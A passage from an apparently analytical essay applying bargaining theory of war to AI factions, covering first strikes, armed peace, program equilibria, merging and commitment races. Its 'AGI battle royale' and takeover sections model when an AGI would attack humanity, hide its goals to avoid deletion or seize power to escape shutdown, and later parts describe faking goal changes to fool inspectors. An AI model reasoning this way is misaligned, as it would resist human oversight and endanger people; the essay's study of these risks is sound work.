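| Search, then fight | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A does best by searching and fighting, so always using arbitration is not an equilibrium. The commenter found 17 equilibria, all of which involve war at least some of the time.

The result depends on A being able to find and remove the exploit at low cost after B proposes arbitration but before fighting starts. The simulator bases the payment on a war in which A is unprepared, but A can refuse arbitration and fight prepared. If the search cost more than 8, A would prefer to accept, and always using arbitration would be an equilibrium. Having the simulator assume that A had already searched would not help, because B would then owe 20 even with an exploit and would rather attack at once, losing 6 on average. The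 commenter thought that other versions of the game probably have equilibria in which both sides always use arbitration. A simulated war is therefore most promising when neither side's strength depends on a secret that the other could easily neutralise.

### Would more intelligent factions agree on the odds?

Some disagreements about who would win come from bias or from the difficulty of the calculation, and more intelligence should reduce these. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" once their estimates are common knowledge. But his proof assumes that the agents started with the same prior beliefs, and civilisations that arose separately might not have.

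Intelligence helps less when each side hides facts. In the opening example, A makes no mistake, so a cleverer A would make the same low offer. Cleverer factions could also invent more secret weapons and fake better evidence of strength. Even honest factions might remain uncertain about each other. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the only way to learn how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight might be to run compute-intensive simulations of its behaviour in many situations. It could also be hard to verify that the civilisation had supplied the right information.

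### Many rivals and uncertain allies

With more than two factions, each has to estimate whom the others will support as well as how strong its opponent is. If A attacks B in a world of ten factions, each of the other eight might join A, join B or stay out, which makes 6,561 possible line-ups. Suppose there are three factions, with strengths of 40, 30 and 30, and everyone knows these numbers. By the simplest contest formula, A has a 57 per cent chance of beating B alone, but only 40 per cent if C helps B. If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that C will help B, it puts its own chance of winning at 54 per cent. If B thinks C's help is 80 per cent likely, it puts A's chance at 43 per cent. Although they agree on every faction's strength, A and B can then find a deal only if their combined losses from war would exceed about a tenth of the prize's value.

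Fearon notes that a government may have private information about other states' intentions, among other things. The United States, for example, misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. If state A wrongly believes that C would not defend B, B might be able to correct the mistake by revealing a secret treaty with C. But *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* points out that B may keep the treaty hidden if it fears that the news would provoke an attack.

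Sharing secrets is also riskier when more factions are involved. A might keep its promise not to attack B's weak point, yet tell C where that weak point is. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can decide separately whether to disclose to each faction, but B would still need A to promise not to pass the secret on.

A concession to one rival may also influence the others. Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war because a compromise would suggest to everyone else that it was unwilling to fight. To gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, a small state may even choose a war it expects to lose, as Finland perhaps did against the Soviet Union. If B faces nine rivals, a settlement that looks better than war in one dispute could lead to greater losses in the other eight.

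## Shifting power, first strikes and the cost of armed peace

Two factions that know each other's strength exactly can still go to war. They may agree about who would win today but expect the odds to change, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain after they do. A *preventive war* is one that a side starts now because it expects to be weaker later.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize that is worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is growing, and by tomorrow A's chance will fall to 0.3. Each side loses 0.2 by fighting, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. If A fights today, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.

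B expects only 0.4 from this war, so it has good reason to offer concessions. The most it can give A today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow it will need to give A only what A could get by fighting then, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A would get 1.1 in total, less than it expects from war, so it attacks. If B could bind itself to give A 0.3 tomorrow, A would get 1.3 and B would get 0.7, and both would do better than at war. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that such a guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

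The example assumes that B can dictate terms tomorrow. B would expect 0.5 from a war then, so by bargaining hard A might get as much as 0.5, and if A expected more than 0.2 it would not attack today. Powell identifies shifts in power so large that bargaining skill makes no difference. If A's chance of winning today were 0.9, fighting now would be worth 1.6 to A. Peace could give A at most 1 today and 0.5 tomorrow, so it would attack however well it bargained.

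If the rivalry goes on indefinitely, a single day's gift counts for little. Powell's condition then implies that a declining faction which values the future almost as much as the present will attack if

fall in its chance of winning > *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

where *w* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough.

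The fall also has to happen faster than the sides can renegotiate. A loss of 40 percentage points spread over ten rounds of bargaining is only four points a round, and B can compensate A for that each round. Two AI systems on one network might renegotiate every second, so even rapid growth could shift power only slightly between offers, unless a breakthrough suddenly made one of them far stronger. Colonies ten light years apart need twenty years to exchange an offer and an answer, and ordinary growth in that time could shift power dangerously.

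Some leaders have reasoned this way. Powell recounts that in November 1937 Hitler told a conference that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45, and that he was determined to solve its "problem of space" by then. But by that estimate Germany was still growing stronger when it invaded Poland in 1939, and in the standard models a rising state waits instead of fighting. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) names Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war anyway.

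### Concessions and rulers

A concession may itself shift the balance of power. Territories such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 strengthened whoever held them. Powell describes Fearon's result that the sides can avoid war even though each concession invites another demand, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. The side making demands takes a little at a time, and each concession leaves its rival just indifferent between giving way and fighting.

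The danger comes when power jumps at some point, as it might when a mountain pass changes hands. Among AI factions, it might jump when one side gains the only factory that makes the best chips. If the side that wants the change can also dictate terms, a jump of any size may cause war between patient rivals. If the other side dictates terms, the jump has to exceed *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) before it can cause war.

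Power can also shift inside a state or an AI civilisation. Powell shows that rulers may choose a war that is bad for their own side because victory would help them stay in charge. Suppose A's rulers get 80 per cent of whatever A has while they rule, and 20 per cent if a group inside A replaces them. Their chance of staying in power is 50 per cent in peacetime and 90 per cent after a victory. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. The war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and defeat would leave everyone in A with nothing.

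A as a whole would do better with any share above 0.54 than with war, and B would concede up to 0.64. But A's rulers expect 0.4 from war and only half of A's share in peace, so they will hold out for a share of 0.8, which B will never concede.

### The advantage of striking first

An advantage in striking first can cause war even when neither side is growing. In the basic bargaining example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning, war meant losses of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, and both sides preferred peace if A's share was between 0.5 and 0.75. If surprise helps the attacker, A wins with probability *p* + *f* when it attacks first and *p* − *f* when B does, so the first-strike advantage is 2*f*.

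A will live with a share *x* only if a surprise attack would bring it no more:

*x* ≥ *p* + *f* − cA

B will live with the remaining 1 − *x* only if that is at least 1 − (*p* − *f*) − cB, which means

*x* ≤ *p* − *f* + cB

Some value of *x* satisfies both conditions only if *p* + *f* − cA ≤ *p* − *f* + cB, or

2*f* ≤ cA + cB

So no division is safe once the first-strike advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.25 in the example. If *f* is 0.1, A needs at least 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.65, so the range of safe divisions is a fifth as wide as before. If *f* is 0.15, A needs at least 0.65 but B will concede only up to 0.6.

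Powell stresses that both sides would still prefer some divisions to the war they end up fighting. With *f* at 0.15, if A strikes first, A expects 0.65 and B expects 0.1. A division that gave A 0.7 and B 0.3 would be better for both. But B could get 0.4 by striking first, so A can't trust B to respect the division.

A faction that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which improves the rival's odds. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) note that a first-strike advantage is therefore strategically equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power.

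The advantage of striking first depends on the weapons. The essay *Colder Wars* lists four features that made a first strike so tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, no defence could stop them, and the victim would have too little warning to respond. An attack through an unknown software flaw could have all four. Forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate make striking first less attractive, and hidden backups might do the same.

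Wars with these causes may be especially hard to limit. In Powell's models, war eliminates one side, which removes the problem permanently. A real faction that fights because it fears a rival's future strength gains little from a victory if the rival can recover. It therefore has a reason to seek the rival's annihilation or permanent disarmament, even if it has no wish to do harm.

### When peace costs more than war

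The standard bargaining model counts the costs of war but treats peace as free. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that this assumption comes from how theorists built the model and is often false, because rivals in anarchy must keep paying for weapons as long as they remain rivals.

Suppose the two sides together spend *a* on arms in every period, while a decisive war would cost them *D* once and let the winner disarm. A *discount factor*, *d*, measures how patient they are: something one period away is worth *d* times as much to them as the same thing now, and something two periods away is worth *d*² times as much. The cost of armed peace is then

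*a* + *ad* + *ad*² + … = *a* ÷ (1 − *d*)

If this is more than *D*, war leaves the two sides with more in total than peace does, so any peaceful division gives at least one side less than it expects from war.

Suppose *a* = 0.05 and *D* = 3. When *d* is 0.95, the discounted losses from arming for ever add up to 1, which is less than *D*, so peace is better. When *d* is 0.99, they add up to 5, so war is better. An AI that expected to run for a million years might have a discount factor very close to 1, so long-lived, patient factions may be more dangerous than short-sighted ones.

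Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, likewise find that patient rivals may fight for a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extend the idea to adversaries who face each other indefinitely and cannot enforce long-term arms agreements.

Whether patience is dangerous depends on the kind of damage war does. *D* is a one-off loss, like a burnt factory that the winner can rebuild. In Powell's version, war destroys a share of everything from then on, so the loss recurs every period, as arms spending does. More patient factions give more weight to both losses, so their choice depends mainly on which is larger per period. If arms take 5 per cent of the factions' resources and war would permanently destroy 10 per cent, even extremely patient factions have no reason to fight just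 to end arms spending, unless attacking brings a large advantage.

President Eisenhower worried about this cost in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government" (quoted in Powell). The United States went on paying for deterrence until the Soviet Union collapsed.

Coe thinks the cost of armed peace explains the Iraq War of 2003. For twelve years the United States had contained Iraq with sanctions, no-fly zones, limited strikes and troops stationed nearby. Containment became more expensive as international support for sanctions eroded. Meanwhile Iraq's army decayed, and American leaders expected an invasion to cost less and less. By Coe's account, they went to war when they expected containment to cost more than war. Coe acknowledges that many more people, having seen the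 war's actual cost, would now say it would have been better to tolerate Iraq's weapons programme.

### Why they do not simply disarm

Peace without weapons would use fewer resources than armed peace or war, but a disarmed faction may be an easy target. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, model two factions that each decide how much to arm and whether to attack, without seeing what the other has chosen. Part of each faction's output is safe, and the winner of a war takes the rest.

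Suppose two factions each produce 50 units, half of which is safe from seizure. If neither arms, each keeps its 50. If one builds even a single weapon and attacks its unarmed rival, it is sure to win. It then has its own 50 units plus 25 from its rival, less whatever the war destroys. Neither has a reason to attack if war would destroy at least a third of everything, because the attacker's 75 units would shrink to 50 or less.

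A poorer faction is more tempted to attack. If one faction produces 80 units and the other 20, the poorer one could end up with as much as 60 by attacking, so war would have to destroy two-thirds of everything to deter it. The richer faction might do better to share. If war would destroy 40 per cent, a gift of 23 units would remove the poorer faction's reason to attack. The richer faction would keep 57 units, compared with an expected 31.5 from war. Such gifts help only when war is destructive enough, and output safe enough, for equally rich factions to remain at peace. If war destroys nothing, unarmed peace is impossible in the model.

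Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count in which 26 of 196 countries have no army. Seven of the 26 have defence or friendship treaties with another country that protects them, an arrangement that is not possible with only two factions.

### Rivals who remain after a victory

Other rivals also weaken the case for fighting to escape the cost of arms. Coe counts any costs of peace that continue after a war as part of the cost of that war. If victory reduces arms spending from *a* to *r* without ending it, war is cheaper only when

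(*a* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *d*) > *D*

For the patient factions with *a* = 0.05, *d* = 0.99 and *D* = 3, a victory that ended all arms spending would save 5. If the winner still needed four-fifths of its weapons to guard against others, victory would save only 1, which is less than the war's cost of 3. War would be worthwhile only if victory removed more than 60 per cent of the need for arms.

Winning a war might not reduce the cost of armed peace at all. A faction that arms to match its strongest rival saves nothing by eliminating a weaker one. A civilisation that has beaten every enemy it knows about may keep its weapons in case there are others. War also exhausts the winner while bystanders keep their strength.

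The protection that other rivals provide can end, though. When only two factions are left, victory would end the winner's need to arm, as far as either faction knows.

### The "AGI battle royale"

According to the "AGI battle royale" argument, a world with many AGIs, each pursuing a single goal without limit, would descend into a war of all against all. If one is trying to turn the universe into paperclips and another into pencils, each is a mortal threat to the other. An AGI's next version is also a threat to it if the developers have changed the goal. An AGI can gather strength by waiting, but new rivals keep appearing, and one of them may overtake it.

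In the argument's simple model, an AGI's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AGIs that would then fight each other. The table shows two cases in which an AGI begins alone, with a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity.

| Yearly growth | Chance of final victory if it attacks now | If it attacks in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Its strength doubles; the number of AGIs grows by half | 1% | 5.6% |
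| Its strength grows by half; the number of AGIs doubles | 1% | 0.2% |

In the first case the AGI should wait until its chance against humanity stops growing. In the second it should attack immediately, because its prospects will get worse. Weak AGIs would therefore launch one attack after another and fail, which would give people plenty of warning. Other AGIs might sabotage the developers of their rivals, form short-lived alliances or gang up on whichever was closest to winning.

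Different goals alone would not lead to this, because even a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser could both gain by dividing the universe instead of fighting over it. One reply to the argument is therefore that two AGIs could agree to a "values handshake" and pursue a mixture of their goals, such as 70 per cent red paperclips and 30 per cent blue. Sceptics answer that two AGIs, like two superpowers, could not guarantee such a contract, because each would keep scheming to get the other's share. The main disagreement is then over whether AGIs could make their promises binding.

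Powell's condition for preventive war suggests that a strong AGI about to be overtaken is more likely to attack than the weak AGIs on which the argument focuses. An AGI with a 1 per cent chance of winning can lose at most one percentage point by waiting. If it is patient, it would attack only if war would destroy less than about 1 per cent of the prize. Otherwise a small concession could satisfy it. An AGI that has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but will have only 5 per cent once a new model appears, would attack unless war destroyed more than about 35 per cent of the prize, because nobody could credibly promise it enough to make waiting worthwhile.

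This reasoning assumes that someone makes the weak AGI an offer. If its developers are about to delete it without offering it anything, it may have nothing to lose by attacking, however unlikely it is to win. An AGI that hides its goals because it fears deletion may never receive an offer either.

The argument also includes a game between two AGIs that could cooperate against humanity before fighting each other. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 50. If one attacks first, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. If both attack, each gets 20. Each AGI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both waited, which makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*.

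The reasoning behind the first-strike inequality gives the same answer: each could get 51 by attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 51. But the total is only 2 points short, so a small penalty for betrayal could make a large difference. If the penalty took slightly more than one extra point from an attacker, an AGI that expected the other to wait would do better to wait too. Peace would then be an equilibrium, though each would still attack if it expected the other to.

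An AGI that attacked a competitor would still face all the others, and would have shown them that it was dangerous. If they would gang up on the leader, as predicted, the leader has a good reason not to strike.

### AI takeover and human pre-emption

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would seize power from the people who can switch it off. The AI earns one unit of reward in every step that it runs. In each step there is a probability *q* that people shut it down for ever. The AI can take over at a one-off cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. With the discount factor *d*, cooperating is worth

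1 ÷ (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

to the AI, while taking over immediately is worth

*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) − *C*

The AI takes over if the second number is larger.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown in each step | Takeover is worthwhile if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

Patience is dangerous here, as in the armed-peace example, because an AI bears the losses from fighting once but keeps the benefit for ever. The first AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, while the impatient third one would put up with a 50 per cent risk.

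Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace, but both sides can leave each other alone if the AI would lose by attacking. Saklakov proposes building AIs that value human safety and control so much that no takeover could be worth it to them. People would also have to be able to tell that they had succeeded, or they might attack an AI that meant no harm.

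The results depend heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the first AI in the table would need about a 51 per cent chance of success before it tried, even if the attempt had no other downside. Saklakov also conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from seizing power could destabilise a world containing several. This could be wrong if the other AIs would help people resist that AI.

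The two sides also cannot bargain in this model. The AI attacks only because people might switch it off. If people could bind themselves never to switch it off, cooperation would be worth 100 to the first AI and a takeover at most 99, so it would have no reason to attack. But people would give up an important safeguard, and the AI would have to believe they could not change their minds.

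## Binding agreements between machine factions

In the two-day example, the rising faction would have avoided war if it could have bound itself to give its rival 0.3 of the prize on the second day. A government cannot do that, because a later government can break the treaty. A faction made of software could let rivals read the program that makes its decisions. It could also rewrite its own goals so that it no longer wants to break its word, or it could even merge with its rival.

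### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the others before it chooses a move. The programs are in *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the battle royale argument, two AGIs each get 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 51, one point more than it would get by waiting. Suppose both AGIs submit the same program, which waits if the other program's text is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Both then wait, and each gets 50. If one AGI submits anything else, the texts differ and the other's program attacks, so the AGI that cheated gets at most 20 and loses at least 30 points by cheating.

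The idea works for any number of players. Each program checks the text of all the others, and if one differs, the rest choose the moves that hold its owner to the lowest payoff they can. Tennenholtz proves that, as with conditional disclosure, this can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure with all the others against it. But the theorem covers only one player cheating at a time, and it doesn't guarantee peace, because two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium.

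Matching texts is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one program, the other will stop cooperating with it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Civilisations that arose separately would have to agree on a text, character by character, before they could make peace this way.

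A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other side will cooperate, and attacks unless it finds one. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that no opponent can exploit this program if its logic is sound, and that the two sides can write their programs in different languages. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs will cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so such a proof exists and both programs can find it.

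The same logic works against a more trusting program, which waits unless it can prove that the other will attack. Two such programs attack each other, because a proof that they will attack would also cause them to, so factions can't judge a program by how peaceful it looks. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when the trusting program meets the suspicious one, the trusting program waits and the suspicious one attacks.

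It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A program can instead run the other program and see what it does. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one program in the chain cooperates outright, and the ones above it copy that. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average.

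With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same stream of random numbers, so all the simulations stop at the same depth. They also prove that without a shared stream, programs of this kind cannot reach every outcome that text matching can.

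Language models can read strategic programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader. When told to use deception in its own programs, a model sometimes wrote code that seemed designed to mislead its opponent.

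### Merging into one successor

Two factions could also build a new AI that pursues a mixture of their goals, and hand everything over to it. Neither could then break the agreement, because neither would have any forces left.

A theorem by Harsanyi, which *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* extends, says what mixture to use when both founders agree on the probabilities. If the new AI is to leave no Pareto improvement unmade, it should maximise a fixed weighted sum,

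*k* × (A's utility) + (1 − *k*) × (B's utility)

where *k* is the weight on A's goal.

The weight that a joint AI gives each faction's values can depend on the balance of power. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of them and leave the rest to the winner. Each values a share *x* at √*x*, so extra resources matter less the more it already has. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it values war at 0.6 × √0.8 = 0.54, the same as a certain share of 0.29. For B, war is equivalent to a certain share of 0.13. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.29 and 0.87 to war. A joint AI that gives A's values a weight of *k* and B's a weight of 1 − *k* would give A a share of *k*² ÷ (*k*² + (1 − *k*)²), which falls in that range if *k* is between 0.39 and 0.72.

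| A's chance of winning a war | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Weights on A's goal that produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.29 to 0.87 | 0.39 to 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.92 |

A weighted sum works badly if each side values every unit equally. With a weight of 0.51 on paperclips and 0.49 on staples, and both equally easy to make, the joint AI would make nothing but paperclips. The staple-maker would never agree to that, but it might agree to let a lottery choose the joint AI's goal, if each side had the same chance of winning as in a war. Both sides can hand over their forces before the draw, so the loser, unlike the loser of an ordinary lottery, would have nothing to fight with.

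Before it gives up its forces, each side needs to know that the joint AI has the agreed goals and no back door, and that its rival is handing over everything, with no weapons or copies in reserve. The factions could build the joint AI in a place that both can watch, and transfer their resources in stages. Suppose A has 60 units of strength and B has 40, and each hands over half. The joint AI then has 50, A has 30 and B has 20. If B now stops while A hands over the rest, the joint AI will have 80, four times B's strength, so B has little to gain by holding back. The early stages are riskier because the joint AI is still weaker than either founder.

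Some AIs may be unable to merge. A neural network's goals may be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can extract them and combine them with another network's goals. An AI that its human owners can shut down or alter may also be unable to merge with one that nobody controls, since the merged AI could not be both controlled and uncontrolled.

### Rewriting one's own goals

A less drastic option is for a faction to change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions under which an AGI would usually do this: it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of the change.

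The rising faction B in the two-day example could meet all three. Tomorrow, B could gain 0.2 by giving A only 0.1 instead of the promised 0.3. Suppose B changes its goals today so that breaking the promise counts as a loss of more than 0.2. B will then keep its promise, and if A can see the change, there is no reason for war. B does better than it would by fighting, so the change is worthwhile even by its old goals. B will not want to undo the change tomorrow, because it will then judge by its new goals.

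A faction could protect itself from threats in the same way, by giving itself an enormous penalty for paying blackmailers. Blackmailers who can see the penalty have no reason to threaten the faction. But Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed its goals so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, the other will probably give in. If both have made this change, neither gets anything. Demanding $80 in this way is close to blackmail, but asking for $50 is not. A faction that refused every demand would also be unable to make concessions to an enemy when that was its least harmful option.

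Changing one's goals can also go badly wrong later. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by both changing their goals to value the two products equally. They then meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so both agree. The original paperclip maximiser has voluntarily changed its goals twice and ended up opposed to paperclips. It could have avoided this by refusing any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally would then have trusted it less.

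### Checking that a promise is real

All of this fails if a faction can show one program and run another. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might really change its goals but hide a virus near its code to change them back later. The new version would not want its goals changed back and might put a lot of resources into searching for the virus, but its partners would still have to worry that it had missed something.

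Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees, program equilibria produce only the outcomes that were already equilibria when neither side could read the other's code. In the game between the two AGIs, both would attack. Testing a program from the outside may not be enough, because a faction can change how its program behaves in situations the tests don't cover.

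Inspection does not have to be perfect, though. Duclaux and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight simple programs and varied transparency, meaning how much each program learned about its opponent's identity, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure that their opponent was one they would choose to cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold depends on the programs, but the jump suggests that a small loss of transparency could end a stable peace. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when transparency was complete.

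Even when inspection is thorough, a faction might bind the copy that its rivals can inspect and hide an unbound one on a distant moon. However, Miller and colleagues note that an AGI spread over light years would have to store its code in many places, which makes its goals more likely to leak.

A large gap in power also makes agreement harder. A faction with nothing to fear from the others gains little by binding itself, and Miller and colleagues expect an AGI that quickly became the most powerful to keep its original goals. A weaker faction might also be unable to understand the stronger one's code, which would prevent it from checking the promises its survival depends on.

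Distance weakens any agreement that relies on a quick response. If a colony ten light years from its partner secretly changes its program, it has at least twenty years to profit from cheating before the partner's response can arrive. If the colony sends a copy of its program for inspection, the partner learns only what the colony was running when it sent the copy, at least ten years earlier.

More factions mean more agreements to verify. Ten factions form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 99 per cent chance of verifying its agreement correctly, the chance that all 45 succeed is only 64 per cent. If factions verify agreements by matching the text of their programs, a harmless copying error in one program would turn the other nine factions against its owner.

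### Commitment races

Even with perfect inspection, the factions would still have to decide which agreement to make. Every division that both prefer to war could be a program equilibrium, so each faction would like to be the first to bind itself to the division that suits it best. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could make the ability to bind oneself dangerous. He describes agents that look only at future consequences, ignoring who started a dispute, as "bullies", because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both do it at once.

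In the basic bargaining example, a settlement had to give A between 0.5 and 0.75 of the prize. Suppose A can bind itself to fight if it is offered less than 0.74, while B can bind itself to concede no more than 0.51. If neither binds itself, they settle in the middle of the range. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.51, 0.49 |
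| A binds itself | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.25 |

If A binds itself when B has already done so, the resulting war leaves A only 0.01 worse off than giving way, whereas A gains 0.115 if B has not bound itself. Each side therefore stands to gain much more than it could lose. In the peaceful equilibria, one side binds itself and the other gives way. But if they choose without seeing each other's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which each binds itself with probability 0.92, and war breaks out 85 per cent of the time. More modest demands make war much less likely. If A would insist on only 0.65 and B would concede up to 0.6, the chance of war in the same kind of equilibrium is 4 per cent.

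In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AGIs each resolve, long before they meet, to punish bullies, but they differ slightly about what counts as bullying. One accepts the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. The other accepts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning in the merger example, the first rule gives A 59.2 per cent of the resources and the second gives it 59.0 per cent. If A had bound itself to the first rule and B to the second, they would fight over less than half a per cent of the resources, and the war would destroy a fifth of the total.

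Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may commit unwisely, because each has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. An agent that first studies its rivals may discover that one has already committed, in which case its best option is to give in. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, even though all would benefit if everyone learned more first.

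Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AGI could do it by editing its code, and that an AGI might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. People also fight more often under anarchy. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disastrous commitments, but does not claim that such commitments are the default outcome.

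*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could avoid simulating its rivals until it had made its commitment, so that their commitments could not influence it. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the scheme might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

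To limit the damage from overlapping claims, each side could bind itself in advance to let nobody have any part of the prize that both claim. In the dispute over the two fairness rules, this would waste less than half a per cent of the resources and avoid war. Neither side would gain by claiming more, because the extra would fall in the disputed part, and a small additional penalty would leave a side that overclaimed worse off. But both sides have to adopt this rule before they commit to anything stricter, and civilisations that bind themselves before they meet would each have to think of it independently.

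## Why a settlement can fail when there are three or more factions

Tennenholtz's matching programs keep the peace because no faction gains by changing its program alone. But with three factions, two can change their programs together. The two-sided bargaining model omits this possibility. In that model, A and B always have some division that both prefer to war, but a third faction gives each of them another target and a possible partner.

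Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and dispute a prize worth 1. Any two of them can seize it from the third, which destroys a part *w*, and then share the remaining 1 − *w*. A peaceful division that gives them *a*, *b* and *c* is safe only if every pair already holds at least as much as it could seize:

*a* + *b* ≥ 1 − *w*

*b* + *c* ≥ 1 − *w*

*a* + *c* ≥ 1 − *w*

Each share appears twice on the left and the shares add up to 1, so adding the three lines gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/3. However the prize is divided, some pair holds 2/3 of it or less, and that pair gains by attacking if war destroys less than a third of the prize.

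If *w* is 0.1, A and B can turn an equal division into 0.45 each by attacking C. C can respond by offering B 0.5 to join it against A, which would leave C with 0.4. A can then offer C 0.45 to join it against B. Every plan of attack leaves one faction out, and that faction can always make a better offer to one of the other two. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away, and in this example it is empty. An enforceable treaty would not help, because some pair would always do better by refusing to sign it.

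The problem gets worse with more factions. If any three of five equal factions can beat the other two, war would have to destroy at least 40 per cent of the prize before any division is safe. If any 51 of 101 equal factions can beat the rest, it would have to destroy almost half.

These figures assume that the larger side is sure to win. Under the simplest contest formula, two of three equal factions fighting together beat the third two times in three. Because war destroys part of the prize, they expect less from attacking than the 2/3 they hold under an equal division. When the decisiveness parameter *m* is 2, they win 80 per cent of the time, and attacking pays if war destroys less than a sixth of the prize. The danger is therefore greater when numbers decide wars than when luck plays a large part.

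The core is also not empty if A can beat B and C together. If A could seize everything at a loss of 0.1, no group could do better by rejecting a division that gave A 0.9, though B and C would have only 0.1 between them.

### Partners who may turn on each other

The attackers in this example trust each other to share what they seize. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three rulers who cannot commit to sharing. In peace, each ruler's share of the benefits equals its share of the total strength. After a victory, the winners may fight each other.

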